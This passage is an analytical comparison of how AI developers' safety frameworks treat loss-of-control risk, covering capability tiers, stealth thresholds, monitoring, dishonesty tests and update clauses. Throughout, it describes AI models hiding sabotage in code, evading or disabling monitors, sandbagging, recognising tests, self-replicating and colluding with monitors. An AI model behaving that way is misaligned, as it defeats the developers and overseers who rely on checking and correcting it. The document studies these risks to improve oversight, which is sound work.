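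Anthropic's commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines by the threshold for automated AI research, so reaching the separate misalignment threshold does not by itself require a delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protections, delaying if necessary. In other situations it "would strongly consider pausing".

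Anthropic must obtain outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that meets the definition of highly capable and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic determined that it had met the automated research threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, so it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable.

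Anthropic recommends a stricter version of the sabotage argument for models past that threshold. By then, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind a company's risk assessments, so the developer should consider whether those systems have manipulated the key evidence. Anthropic's plan for this stage includes systematic tests of its models' inclinations, supported by mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Anthropic will also attack its own auditing methods to see whether they miss anything.

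### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI last revised its voluntary Preparedness Framework in April 2025. AI self-improvement is the framework's only Tracked Category directly concerned with loss of control. Long-range autonomy, self-replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards are only Research Categories, so no test result in them requires OpenAI to act.

The framework also contains safeguards against misalignment, but according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, only the cybersecurity category triggers them. A model that deceived people skilfully but was poor at hacking would not trigger them. OpenAI has some reason to connect cybersecurity with misalignment, since a model that can break into computers has more ways to escape its restrictions. But a model with legitimate access to a company's code does not need to break in. According to the commentary, the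 2025 version's coverage of misalignment during internal use is much better than the previous version's single sentence on alignment, but the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not say how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI, by contrast, names loss of control as a category. Its broad definition includes a model that evades its developer's or user's controls, and autonomous conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it. OpenAI sets three tiers, which refer to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts.

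| Tier | Ability | Concealment | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but falls short of expert humans | Shows basic awareness of its situation when testers draw it out, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios | Completes well-defined coding tasks; can recognise a test if prompted; may subtly underperform when told to |
| 2 | Has about the same impact as an expert human on complex, sustained tasks, with some strengths and weaknesses | Can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought | Completes complex software projects from start to finish; can insert subtle flaws that survive expert review; can exploit gaps in monitoring if it has an incentive |
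| 3 | Outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and works autonomously for long periods | Is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control | Outperforms world experts on open-ended projects; avoids detection while carrying out detailed plans; can gain resources despite active countermeasures |

Each tier combines ability with concealment, but one can improve without the other. A model could outperform the best human experts while leaving every deception visible in its chain of thought. OpenAI does not explain whether such a model belongs in Tier 3 for its ability or in Tier 1 for its poor concealment. Separate scales for ability and concealment would avoid this problem and show which safeguard was failing.

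Tier 2 is hard to test for, because a model that can evade many kinds of evaluation could also make itself look like a Tier 1 model. Testers can partly get around this by instructing a model to deceive them and measuring how well it does, but a model that underperforms on purpose will do badly on that test too. OpenAI's general rules help somewhat. It treats the ability a model shows in a single round of testing as a minimum, since later users may draw out more. It also considers expert attacks on the model, outside evaluations and the quality of the tests before making an overall judgement. For some models, OpenAI has assumed that a threshold was crossed because it could not rule this out. If it always did so, a model would gain little from a successful deception, but OpenAI does not promise to.

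OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement" and warns that they may change substantially. Yet none of the three descriptions includes a measure of self-improvement. The settled threshold for it is in the Preparedness Framework.

The same rule applies to every category in the document, and no tier has its own list of required safeguards. If the residual risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further measures make it acceptable. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI must record why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. The rule covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses only internally, where the risk comes from evading oversight. OpenAI does not specify which cases, which is a significant gap because companies often use their most advanced model internally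 before releasing it.

OpenAI's answers in the two documents can be consistent. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds only for risks that OpenAI thinks it can measure, and researchers could reasonably doubt that anyone has a good test for undermining safeguards. Regulators want an answer before the science is ready, so OpenAI has given them a provisional one. When it announced the legal document, OpenAI also said that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

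Under this arrangement, OpenAI still reserves its strictest response, a halt to development, for the Critical level of self-improvement. The legal document defines loss of control much more broadly but sets no tier at which development must stop. Neither document would clearly require OpenAI to stop developing a model that could evade every available monitor but was not exceptionally capable at AI research and not at a Critical level in any other category.

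Since August 2026, OpenAI has been adding rules outside both documents. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Its monitoring, which had focused on the work it considered riskiest, now covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

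OpenAI went further on 28 September, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, and was still working on a framework to codify that standard. On 16 September, OpenAI had set out a separate process for investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports from the previous six months.

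These additions deal with internal use and training much more directly than either framework does. But no update clause covers a rule that appears only in a blog post, so OpenAI could drop it without the review and published justification required for a material change to the legal document.

### Google DeepMind's tracked level

Google DeepMind began in February 2025 with "instrumental reasoning" levels, which concern a model's ability to work out what would help it reach a goal, including hiding what it is doing. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, describes thresholds for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The company extended its misalignment provisions in version 3.0, released in September 2025, which Axios covered in *Google AI risk document spotlights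 risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

Until April 2026, Google DeepMind treated misalignment as a separate risk category, which it labelled exploratory. In version 3.1 of its framework, the company merged this category with automated AI research and created a Stealth and Situational Awareness level. Stealth here means the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness means the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting where the model is running. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

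Under this wording, doubt about whether a model could escape supervision is enough to meet the threshold. Google DeepMind does not need to catch a model escaping or show that it would probably succeed. Unlike Anthropic, it does not consider how much people rely on the model when deciding whether the threshold applies. It considers access and use afterwards, when it assesses the risk.

Once a model reaches the level, Google DeepMind will periodically assess the residual risk from misalignment, taking into account the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the company's defences. The company must find the risk acceptable before releasing the model externally or using it internally for high-risk work, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. If the risk of internal use is too high, the company will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought,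 limiting its access, auditing it or training it to behave as intended.

Google DeepMind can find the risk acceptable either by showing that its safeguards have reduced the danger enough or by concluding that the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. The second option has the same weakness as the evidence about inclination in Anthropic's argument. The rule would be stronger if it always required some evidence from safeguards, because a model reaches this level by being good at stealth and at reading its surroundings.

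The new level is a tracked level, meant for harm that is significant but not severe. The requirements are therefore lighter than at a critical level:

- Google DeepMind sets early alert thresholds only for critical levels.
- It requires a safety case only at critical levels.
- Its stated aim of informing governments about an unmitigated danger to public safety applies only to critical levels.

These stricter requirements apply to misalignment only when a model also reaches one of the critical levels for accelerating or automating AI research. Google DeepMind reasons that misalignment risks may begin at the tracked level and become severe as models get better at AI research. This makes sense for a model that can hide its actions but do little else, but is less convincing for one that maintains Google's security systems. Such a model might cause severe harm without advancing AI research. Google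 DeepMind recognises that use as high-risk but would still require only the lighter assessment for it.

Google DeepMind is stricter about misalignment than about misuse in one respect. When it assesses misuse risk, it may consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. Its list of factors for misalignment omits this and includes the model's inclinations and any past incidents instead. This distinction is right, because a competitor's unsafe model does not make Google's own model less likely to sabotage Google. Google DeepMind still allows such comparisons when it decides how securely to store a model's weights. Anthropic allows comparisons with other developers for any of its risks, but its board and trust must approve when the comparisons play a major role.

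The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the tracked levels an improvement but criticises the thin governance section and the reliance on internal judgement. That criticism matters particularly here because Google DeepMind leaves the decision on acceptable risk to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it, and gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable. An outsider could learn that a model had reached the level but have no way to tell whether the company had judged it correctly.

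### One model under all three companies' rules

A hypothetical model completes software projects lasting several weeks about as well as an expert engineer. When testers ask it to, it plants flaws in code that experienced reviewers miss, and it can often tell when it is being tested. Nobody has seen it hide a flaw without instructions. It is not better than the best human experts and could not replace a company's research staff. Its developer wants to sell it and use it on the code that trains future models.

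| Framework | Does the model reach a threshold? | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Probably not as an ordinary product with little access, but probably yes once it works on training code | Describe the model's capabilities, inclinations, monitoring and risk in a Risk Report |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Probably High for self-improvement; no threshold for hiding flaws | Apply misalignment safeguards only if the model is also High for cyber |
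| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Matches the examples for Tier 2, but perhaps not the full description | Reduce residual risk to an acceptable level before release, and in some cases for internal use |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Probably the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | Find the residual risk acceptable before release or high-risk internal use |

At Anthropic, the result depends on where the model is used. A customer who uses it to build a shopping app gives it little opportunity to make a global catastrophe more likely. When the same model works on Anthropic's own training code, it has sensitive access and could influence its successors. Anthropic could no longer argue that the model is unable to hide sabotage, because the tests show that it can fool reviewers. To meet its own recommendation, the company would need evidence from monitoring, restricted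 access and the model's inclinations. If Anthropic determined that the model posed significantly more risk than models it had already analysed publicly, it would also have to publish an analysis within 30 days, even if the model was only used internally.

The imagined model fits two of OpenAI's Tier 2 examples almost exactly, since it completes complex projects and hides flaws from experts. The full description also requires it to reliably evade other detection methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring. If the model writes out its plan to hide a flaw, a monitor could catch it, and OpenAI could argue that the model has not reached Tier 2, though a cautious company would place it there anyway. The Preparedness Framework would probably rate the model High for self-improvement because it could serve as a very capable engineering assistant, but its ability to hide flaws would not affect that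 rating.

Google DeepMind would be much more concerned with the model's stealth and its ability to recognise tests than with its engineering skill. Fooling expert reviewers is good evidence that the model can get around basic oversight, so the company would struggle to rule out a loss of control. It would have to assess the risk before letting the model automate AI research, but it would need a safety case only if use of the model had substantially accelerated AI progress or the model could fully automate a research team's work.

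All three companies would probably rely on monitoring to make the model acceptable. Adding more checks helps less if they share a weakness. Suppose human reviewers and an automated monitor each miss one hidden flaw in ten. One flaw in a hundred gets past both if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten does if they miss the same flaws. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can catch what code review misses, but only when the model writes down the relevant reasoning. A developer therefore needs to test its checks together, against a model that is trying to defeat them.

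Now suppose staff discover that the model hid a flaw that nobody had asked for. The model is no more capable than before, but there is new evidence about its inclinations. Google DeepMind could no longer plausibly conclude that the model was very unlikely to misbehave, so its case would have to rest on safeguards. Anthropic would lose an important part of its argument that the risk of sabotage is low. OpenAI's tiers mostly describe what a model can do, so the discovery might not move the model to a higher tier, but it should raise OpenAI's estimate of the residual risk.

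Even then, none of the four documents would automatically require the developer to stop training the model. Anthropic's commitments to delay would not apply, because the model could not replace the research staff and, by assumption, has not dramatically accelerated progress. Google DeepMind requires adequate security for further development, but does not require sufficient misalignment safeguards until release or high-risk internal use. In its legal document, OpenAI links approval for continued development to acceptable risk, but explicitly prohibits only deployment. The requirement most likely to interrupt training is OpenAI's August rule that staff must pause an activity when they cannot dismiss a serious alert, which OpenAI published outside both of its frameworks.

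## Loss of control in other companies' frameworks, and why the treatments differ

The companies outside the three largest range from Meta, which has written detailed tests for loss of control, to Cohere and G42, whose frameworks omit it. Several changed how they treat the risk in 2026. In December 2025, Meta had no loss-of-control category and Microsoft covered the risk only through its rules on autonomy, but both now name it. xAI named the risk earlier and has since dropped the only number it had attached to it.

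### Meta's two-stage tests

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* reached version 2 on 7 April 2026, and Meta announced it together with a safety report on its Muse Spark model. The framework's definition of loss of control is close to the usual one, but it also requires that people have no practical way to regain control and that the system could greatly affect the real world.

The company tests for the failure of two control mechanisms, because it thinks many catastrophes would involve the same few mechanisms failing. It does not try to list the catastrophes that might follow, since it thinks nobody can foresee many of them. Staff might lose the ability to judge a model's safety before release, either because new abilities arrive faster than staff can evaluate them or because the model's behaviour in tests stops predicting its behaviour in use. They might also lose the ability to monitor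 a model in operation, because it disables the monitors or learns to act in ways the monitors miss.

| Failure | Checkpoint | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cannot evaluate the model before release | Consistently completes software tasks that take a professional at least two hours, or lowers its scores on chosen benchmarks when testers try to elicit this | Does the research work of a senior engineer at Meta, or AI progress accelerates substantially, or the model recognises tests and adapts to them undetected |
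| Staff cannot monitor the model in operation | Carries out a main task and a conflicting side task together with little loss of performance | Finds the monitors and evades or disables them undetected while doing both tasks |

A tester might, for example, ask a model to repair a program and secretly add a change the owner would not want. If the model repairs 90 programs out of 100 when that is its only task, and completes both tasks in 85, the hidden task has barely reduced its success at repairs. Good repairs would then be weak evidence that the model had done nothing else.

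A model that reaches any checkpoint goes on to the harder tests. Nearly all leading models in 2026 will do so, because two hours of professional work is a low threshold for them. For stealth, Meta treats the harder test as met if it cannot rule out the ability with reasonable confidence, much as Google DeepMind does. Meta then uses further threat modelling and a safety case to choose between two ratings. If the rating is "high", Meta will not deploy the model until safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. If it is "critical", Meta will not develop the model further until the same condition is met.

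On paper, this makes Meta's rules stricter than those of the three largest developers for a model that can hide flaws from expert reviewers but cannot replace a research staff. If Meta concluded that continuing to develop such a model could substantially contribute to one of its scenarios, it would have to stop until it had working safeguards. But Meta's own executives would make that judgment, and they could rate the model "high" instead and keep training it.

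Meta's measure of accelerating progress is unusually concrete. In its example, models reach the top of new benchmarks within six months of publication, across several fields, and do so for at least two of the latest benchmarks in each field within 18 months. Outsiders can track much of this. But the result depends on how hard researchers make their new benchmarks, so a series of easy ones could make progress appear to accelerate.

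Meta's framework has no threshold for the most familiar scenario, in which a model copies its weights out of the company, acquires money or computing power and replicates itself. Meta lists this as a subject for research, along with the risk that people who rely on AI for supervision gradually lose the skill to do it themselves. A model would usually have to evade monitoring before it could escape, so the existing tests offer some protection. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute counted Meta's provisions among the industry's constructive attempts but judged those attempts inadequate.

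### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI considers loss-of-control scenarios speculative and hard to specify. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, it chose to measure tendencies that might make them more likely, namely deception and sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. It set a limit for only one of these. xAI would deploy a system only if its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test whose name stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge.

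MASK separates lying from being wrong by comparing a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. For example, a model might answer, when asked plainly, that a manufacturer knew about a faulty battery before it recalled the product. Testers then cast the model as the manufacturer's press officer and have a journalist ask the same question. If the model replies that the manufacturer knew nothing, it has lied. The same reply would be a mistake rather than a lie if the model had believed it all along.

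Under a limit of 1 in 2, a model could lie in 499 of 1,000 such situations and still qualify for release. xAI applied the same limit to weak and powerful models. It also made the limit a condition for deployment, so the limit did not cover training or, perhaps, internal use.

AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The objection has good grounds, because lying under pressure is often a form of obedience. The press officer lies about batteries because its role pushes it to, and an intention to evade its developer would give a model no reason to tell that lie. A model that did whatever its operator wanted could therefore score badly on MASK and still be easy to control.

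An average also gives every lie equal weight, although one false answer about whether a model has altered its own monitoring code could matter more than hundreds of misleading press statements. xAI acknowledged that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a model with a low score may still lie when it isn't being tested.

Honesty is relevant to control because developers rely on models to report on their own work, and a model that gives false accounts under mild pressure can't be trusted to report its own mistakes. But the stronger defence of xAI's limit is that outsiders could catch the company breaking it, and they did. Within weeks, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. The company said that the model had weaker dual-use capabilities (those useful for both good and harm) than Grok 4, and that it did not expect people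 to use the model widely as a general assistant.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the limit contained no exception for either reason. Such an exception is also hard to justify, since an agent that edits files and runs programs has more opportunity to escape supervision than a chatbot. Without a published numerical limit, the release would have looked like a routine judgement call.

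xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December, kept the limit on dishonesty, and in April xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) still treated loss of control as one of two main risk axes. But xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, contains no limit on dishonesty and no other number in its place. xAI also removed its ceiling of 1 in 20 on answers to restricted biology and chemistry queries.

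xAI now promises to review "risk tiers" and apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin, but it publishes neither the tiers nor the criteria, so nobody outside the company can tell what result would stop a release. Its measures against loss of control are reasonable: oversight that can keep up with more capable models, training against deception and sycophancy, and tests of AI agents in closed environments.

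xAI still reports a version of the test. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a dishonesty rate of 0.67 percent and calls it "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which the company published in August 2026 under its newer name, gives 1.90 percent. Neither figure is comparable with the 71.9 percent of a year earlier, because the company now uses a corrected version that ignores answers in which the model is obviously playing a role.

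The correction partly addresses the objection about obedience, but it also makes the score depend on what the grader counts as obvious role-play. Without the original score, readers cannot tell an improvement in honesty from a change in grading. They cannot check the Grok 4.6 card's biology claim either. SpaceXAI reports that the model is below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, but the June framework gives no numerical thresholds.

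Meta also uses MASK, with an even looser limit than xAI's. Its example of an acceptable score is at least 40 percent, which would allow lies in up to 60 percent of cases if the score counts honest answers. Its other example is a maximum of 50 percent on a test called Agent Misalignment. But Meta calls both figures illustrative, applies them only to models that have reached a capability checkpoint, and considers them alongside other evidence. That is a more sensible use of MASK than xAI's, although the thresholds would exclude only very dishonest models.

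### Microsoft, Amazon and the smaller developers

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has included loss of control since February. The company has set no threshold and is still researching how to test for the risk and how much of it to accept. Microsoft generally requires a model to rate low or medium on every tracked capability before release, but it cannot apply that rule to loss of control because it has not defined ratings for it.

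For now, Microsoft's rules on advanced autonomy have to fill the gap. They have four levels:

- Low: the model completes a few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour.
- Medium: it completes tasks worth a few hours of work but needs help with complex errors.
- High: it completes a range of general tasks worth several days of work and corrects complex errors itself, or does nearly all coding tasks as well as an expert.
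- Critical: it fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

A model at the high or critical level needs further review and safeguards, and Microsoft will pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk sufficiently. Requiring a lower capability rating works for weapons, because a model that reliably refuses to help with them can rate lower after safeguards, but it works badly for autonomy. Customers want a coding agent because it can work for days without help, and Microsoft can't bring that ability down to "medium" without spoiling the product. The company would do better to rate the danger that remains after monitoring and access limits.

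Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has no category for loss of control. The closest category is automated AI research and development, whose threshold a model reaches only when it can replace human researchers and fully automate the creation of frontier models that pose severe risks. Amazon is concerned that such a model could speed up work on weapons and cyberattacks. In keeping with that concern, its safeguards are meant to stop malicious people from drawing out a dangerous ability.

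Safeguards that block malicious users are poorly suited to loss of control, since there may be no such user. Amazon's commitment to wait for safeguards also covers only public deployment, but a model that can automate AI research is likely to do that work inside the company first.

METR's December 2025 comparison covers five smaller publishers of frameworks. Naver names loss of control directly. It aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. NVIDIA and Magic, which builds coding models, cover loss of control only indirectly, and G42 and Cohere have no provision for it.

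### A Chinese research framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, have written a risk management framework with loss of control as one of its main categories. The framework uses two kinds of threshold: yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards, and red lines, which mark risks that developers should not accept.

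The laboratory has used the framework to test models for strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion. Meta has left the danger of self-replication for later research. Collusion, in which AI systems secretly cooperate, matters to any company that uses one model to monitor another, because the monitor might not report what it detects.

The yellow line is a useful addition because a developer that waits for clear evidence of a red-line ability may have no safeguard ready, particularly if that ability is stealth. But a framework written by researchers does not bind companies that have not adopted it, and a laboratory that tests other developers' models cannot keep those models off the market.

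### Five approaches to one risk

The frameworks fall into five groups, though Meta belongs in more than one.

| Approach | Who uses it | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Google DeepMind, with a level for stealth; OpenAI, with exploratory tiers; Meta; Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | What the model can do |
| Score for behaviour | xAI until June 2026; Meta as supporting evidence | How often the model misbehaves in a test |
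| Argument or judgement, case by case | Anthropic, with its recommended argument against sabotage; xAI since June 2026; DeepSeek; Naver | Whether the company finds the overall risk acceptable |
| Stand-in | Microsoft, Magic and NVIDIA, through autonomy; Amazon and Magic, through automated research | An ability that would make loss of control more likely |
| No mention | Cohere, G42 | Nothing specific to this risk |

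The treatments differ partly because the companies see different sources of danger. Amazon mostly describes malicious users, so it plans to block requests. Meta and Google DeepMind also consider the model itself, so they test whether it can evade their staff's oversight. The law partly explains when companies updated their frameworks. Microsoft attributes its February changes to new rules in the European Union, California and New York, and xAI's June text borrows its terms from the EU's Code of Practice. A company that adds a risk category to meet a legal deadline may well define the risk before it has a way to test for it.

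### Measuring an ability that a model could hide

Capability thresholds avoid the need to judge what a model is inclined to do. But a model skilled at stealth could hide that skill from its testers, which is also a problem for OpenAI's Tier 2.

Ordinary abilities are harder for a model to hide than stealth. A model that pretended it could not write software would have to do so during training, which rewards success, and with customers who expect working code. Staff could notice the gap between its test scores and its everyday performance. This is an advantage of Meta's software checkpoint and Microsoft's autonomy levels. Everyday use provides no similar check on stealth, because customers do not normally ask a model to evade its monitors.

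Developers can also make concealment harder. Meta plans to train test versions of a model on relevant tasks, remove their tendency to refuse, and give them good tools and plenty of computing time. It keeps some tests away from the teams that train the model so they cannot tune it to the questions. These methods can reveal abilities that an ordinary test would miss, but they cannot prove that a model lacks an ability.

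Meta and Google DeepMind therefore act when they cannot rule out stealth. That is the right default, but as models improve, the companies may never be able to rule it out, and every new model would then cross the threshold. The threshold would still trigger safeguards, but it would no longer separate a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. To tell them apart, companies would need evidence about how the models behave and how well the safeguards work.

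A behavioural score supplies some of that evidence. Two equally capable models can differ greatly in how often they deceive people, and a capability threshold does not distinguish between them. But a score reflects only the behaviour a model shows in the test. A bad score is more informative than a good one, because a model has an obvious reason to pretend to be more trustworthy than it is and little apparent reason to pretend to be less. Companies could use a numerical limit to block a release, but they should not treat a passing score as proof of safety.

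### Checking a written argument from outside

No single test covers everything that makes a model controllable. A written argument is probably the best way to assess control of the most capable systems, because it can combine evidence about a model's abilities, access and past behaviour, and about how well it is monitored.

It is also the easiest to skew in the company's favor, because the company that writes the argument wants to release the model, holds most of the evidence and decides when the case is good enough. An outsider can check whether the conclusion follows from the published evidence. But if a company reports that its monitors caught 95 of 100 planted sabotage attempts, a reader can ask about the other five but cannot confirm the 95 or judge whether the attempts were realistic.

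Meta's publication rules would help with part of this. It promises a report for each major release covering its methods, results and reasons for accepting the remaining risk, and it will explain redactions as far as it safely can. Meta is much less open about its assessments of internal use, where loss of control is especially hard for outsiders to notice. It will give the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate", so the public may never see the evidence. xAI commits only to documenting its risk assessments, and the final decision rests on an overall judgement of the evidence.

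Two changes would make such arguments easier to check. Reviewers whom the company cannot overrule could examine the confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. The company could also commit in advance to which findings would defeat its argument, such as a monitor missing more than a stated share of planted attacks. The Grok Code Fast 1 release shows why advance commitments matter. Readers could recognise that xAI was arguing for an exception only because the company had already published a limit.

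### When a stand-in is good enough

Autonomy and automated research are attractive proxies for loss-of-control risk because companies already measure them, often in hours of human work. Most serious loss-of-control scenarios also require a model that can carry out long tasks without help, so if a model cannot do an hour's work unaided, a company can reasonably spend little time on whether the model might take over a data centre.

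The level at which a threshold is set matters more than which capability is used as a proxy for loss of control. Microsoft's high level applies once a model can do several days of general work, which leaves time to prepare before AI systems run the research. Amazon's threshold applies only at full automation. By then a company might depend on its models to write the code, run the safety tests and investigate failures, so it would be relying on those models to help introduce the controls on them.

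If a company uses autonomy as a proxy for loss of control, a high level of autonomy should lead to safeguards against loss of control. Better filters against weapons questions would address a different risk. Limits on access, independent monitoring and a tested way to shut the system down would be more useful.

### Whether a company can leave the risk out

Cohere and G42 have a reasonable case for leaving loss of control out of their frameworks if their models are well behind the best. A model weaker than others already in wide use is unlikely to be the first to escape human control, and general promises about superintelligence would not make such a company's products safer. A small safety team may prevent more harm by working on insecure code or discrimination.

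The case weakens when the company gives its models more power. A less capable agent with permission to change all of a company's software can do damage that a highly capable chatbot cannot. A developer can also catch up quickly by building on another company's model. Microsoft anticipates this by screening any model, its own or another company's, that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the computation used for the original training.

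A developer below the frontier could deal with both problems in a few sentences by explaining why it considers the risk low and naming the change that would bring the risk into scope, such as a certain level of autonomy or access to critical systems. It could start from the illustrative framework for "pre-frontier" developers in METR's *Published company policies*. Amazon has less claim to the defence that it is below the frontier, because it describes its own models as frontier models.

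## How the frameworks say they may be changed

xAI dropped its limit on dishonesty in June 2026. Its earlier commitments did little to prevent this, since its August 2025 framework had promised only that the company intended to publish updates. Other developers have made their frameworks harder to change, though rarely by much. Developers need some freedom to revise their frameworks, because a threshold written for the models of 2024 may measure the wrong thing by 2026. But if a company can change its rules at will, it can do so as soon as they become burdensome.

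### The update clauses compared

The table covers eight frameworks from seven companies. The last five rows use the texts that METR collected in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have issued new versions since then, so their current clauses may differ. "Not stated" means the clause does not cover the point.

| Framework | Regular review | Events that trigger a review | Who proposes and who approves | When the public learns of a change | Record of the change |
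|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No fixed schedule | Not stated | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | On or before the day it takes effect | Changelog of differences; in practice also reasons and marked-up comparisons |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | At least yearly | Significant new information about a risk category | Safety Advisory Group recommends; chief executive or a delegate decides; board can reverse | Not stated | Not stated, though version 2 has a changelog with some reasons |
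| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | At least every 12 months | Changes in law, model capabilities, safeguards or industry standards; incidents affecting the industry | Seven listed officers or groups may propose; legal department runs the process; two board bodies oversee material changes | Within 30 days after a material change | Changelog with reasons for material changes |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | At least yearly | Reasonable grounds to doubt the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review | Not stated | Not stated |
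| Meta, first version | Not stated | Developments in the technology or in understanding of its risks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Every six months | Not stated | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Not stated |
| Amazon | At least yearly | Significant technological developments | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Intends to publish updates | Not stated |

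None of these clauses gives outsiders a fixed period of notice before a change. Anthropic's comes closest, since it requires the company to publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect and to keep the current text on its website. Version 2.2 of its framework was slightly stricter, because it required Anthropic to update the public text before a change took effect.

The clause requires Anthropic to record what changed but not why. The company's changelog usually gives reasons anyway, and its policy page links to marked-up comparisons for recent versions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, also has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. A reader can trace most changes easily, but Anthropic could drop any of these extras without breaking its own rules.

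The trust has less power over the policy than over some of the documents the policy requires. The outside reviewers of a Risk Report need the trust's approval, and so does the report itself when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals pose. But the trust has only a right to be consulted on changes to the policy. The board could therefore remove the trust's other powers under the policy even if the trust objected. Such a clash is unlikely because the trust appoints some of the directors.

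Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its separate list of safety goals, is easier to change. Anthropic names no one who must approve changes. It promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company cannot meet it, and keeps an archive of the goals it has completed or meaningfully modified.

OpenAI's management can change the Preparedness Framework without prior approval from anyone outside management, although the board can reverse its decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that oversees the framework, reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. That person also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can act without the group's participation.

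OpenAI's clause in its legal document is more detailed. The legal department decides which updates the document needs, and material ones go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. OpenAI must publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, the same deadline as in California's SB 53. The clause therefore requires OpenAI to give readers reasons, which Anthropic's does not, but they may appear up to 30 days after the change.

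Google DeepMind has the best rule for when a framework must be updated. Under version 3.0, it must update the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company is no longer following it. The yearly minimum has not mattered so far, because Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, never more than nine months apart. Other companies' yearly reviews require less. OpenAI promises to "review and potentially update" its Preparedness Framework, so it could keep that promise by reviewing the framework and changing nothing.

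Two smaller developers have provisions that the larger ones lack. G42 promises a yearly external review of its framework. Of the twelve companies in METR's collection, only Magic explicitly covers raising a threshold in its update clause. It may raise one if public evidence emerges that models above the old threshold can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. Its board must approve the change, with input from outside advisers on security and AI safety. The other companies' clauses treat raising a threshold much like making a minor correction, except that OpenAI's distinguishes material changes from other changes.

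### Lowering protection without changing the text

A company can also weaken a safeguard while leaving every word of its framework in place, and the update clause then does not apply.

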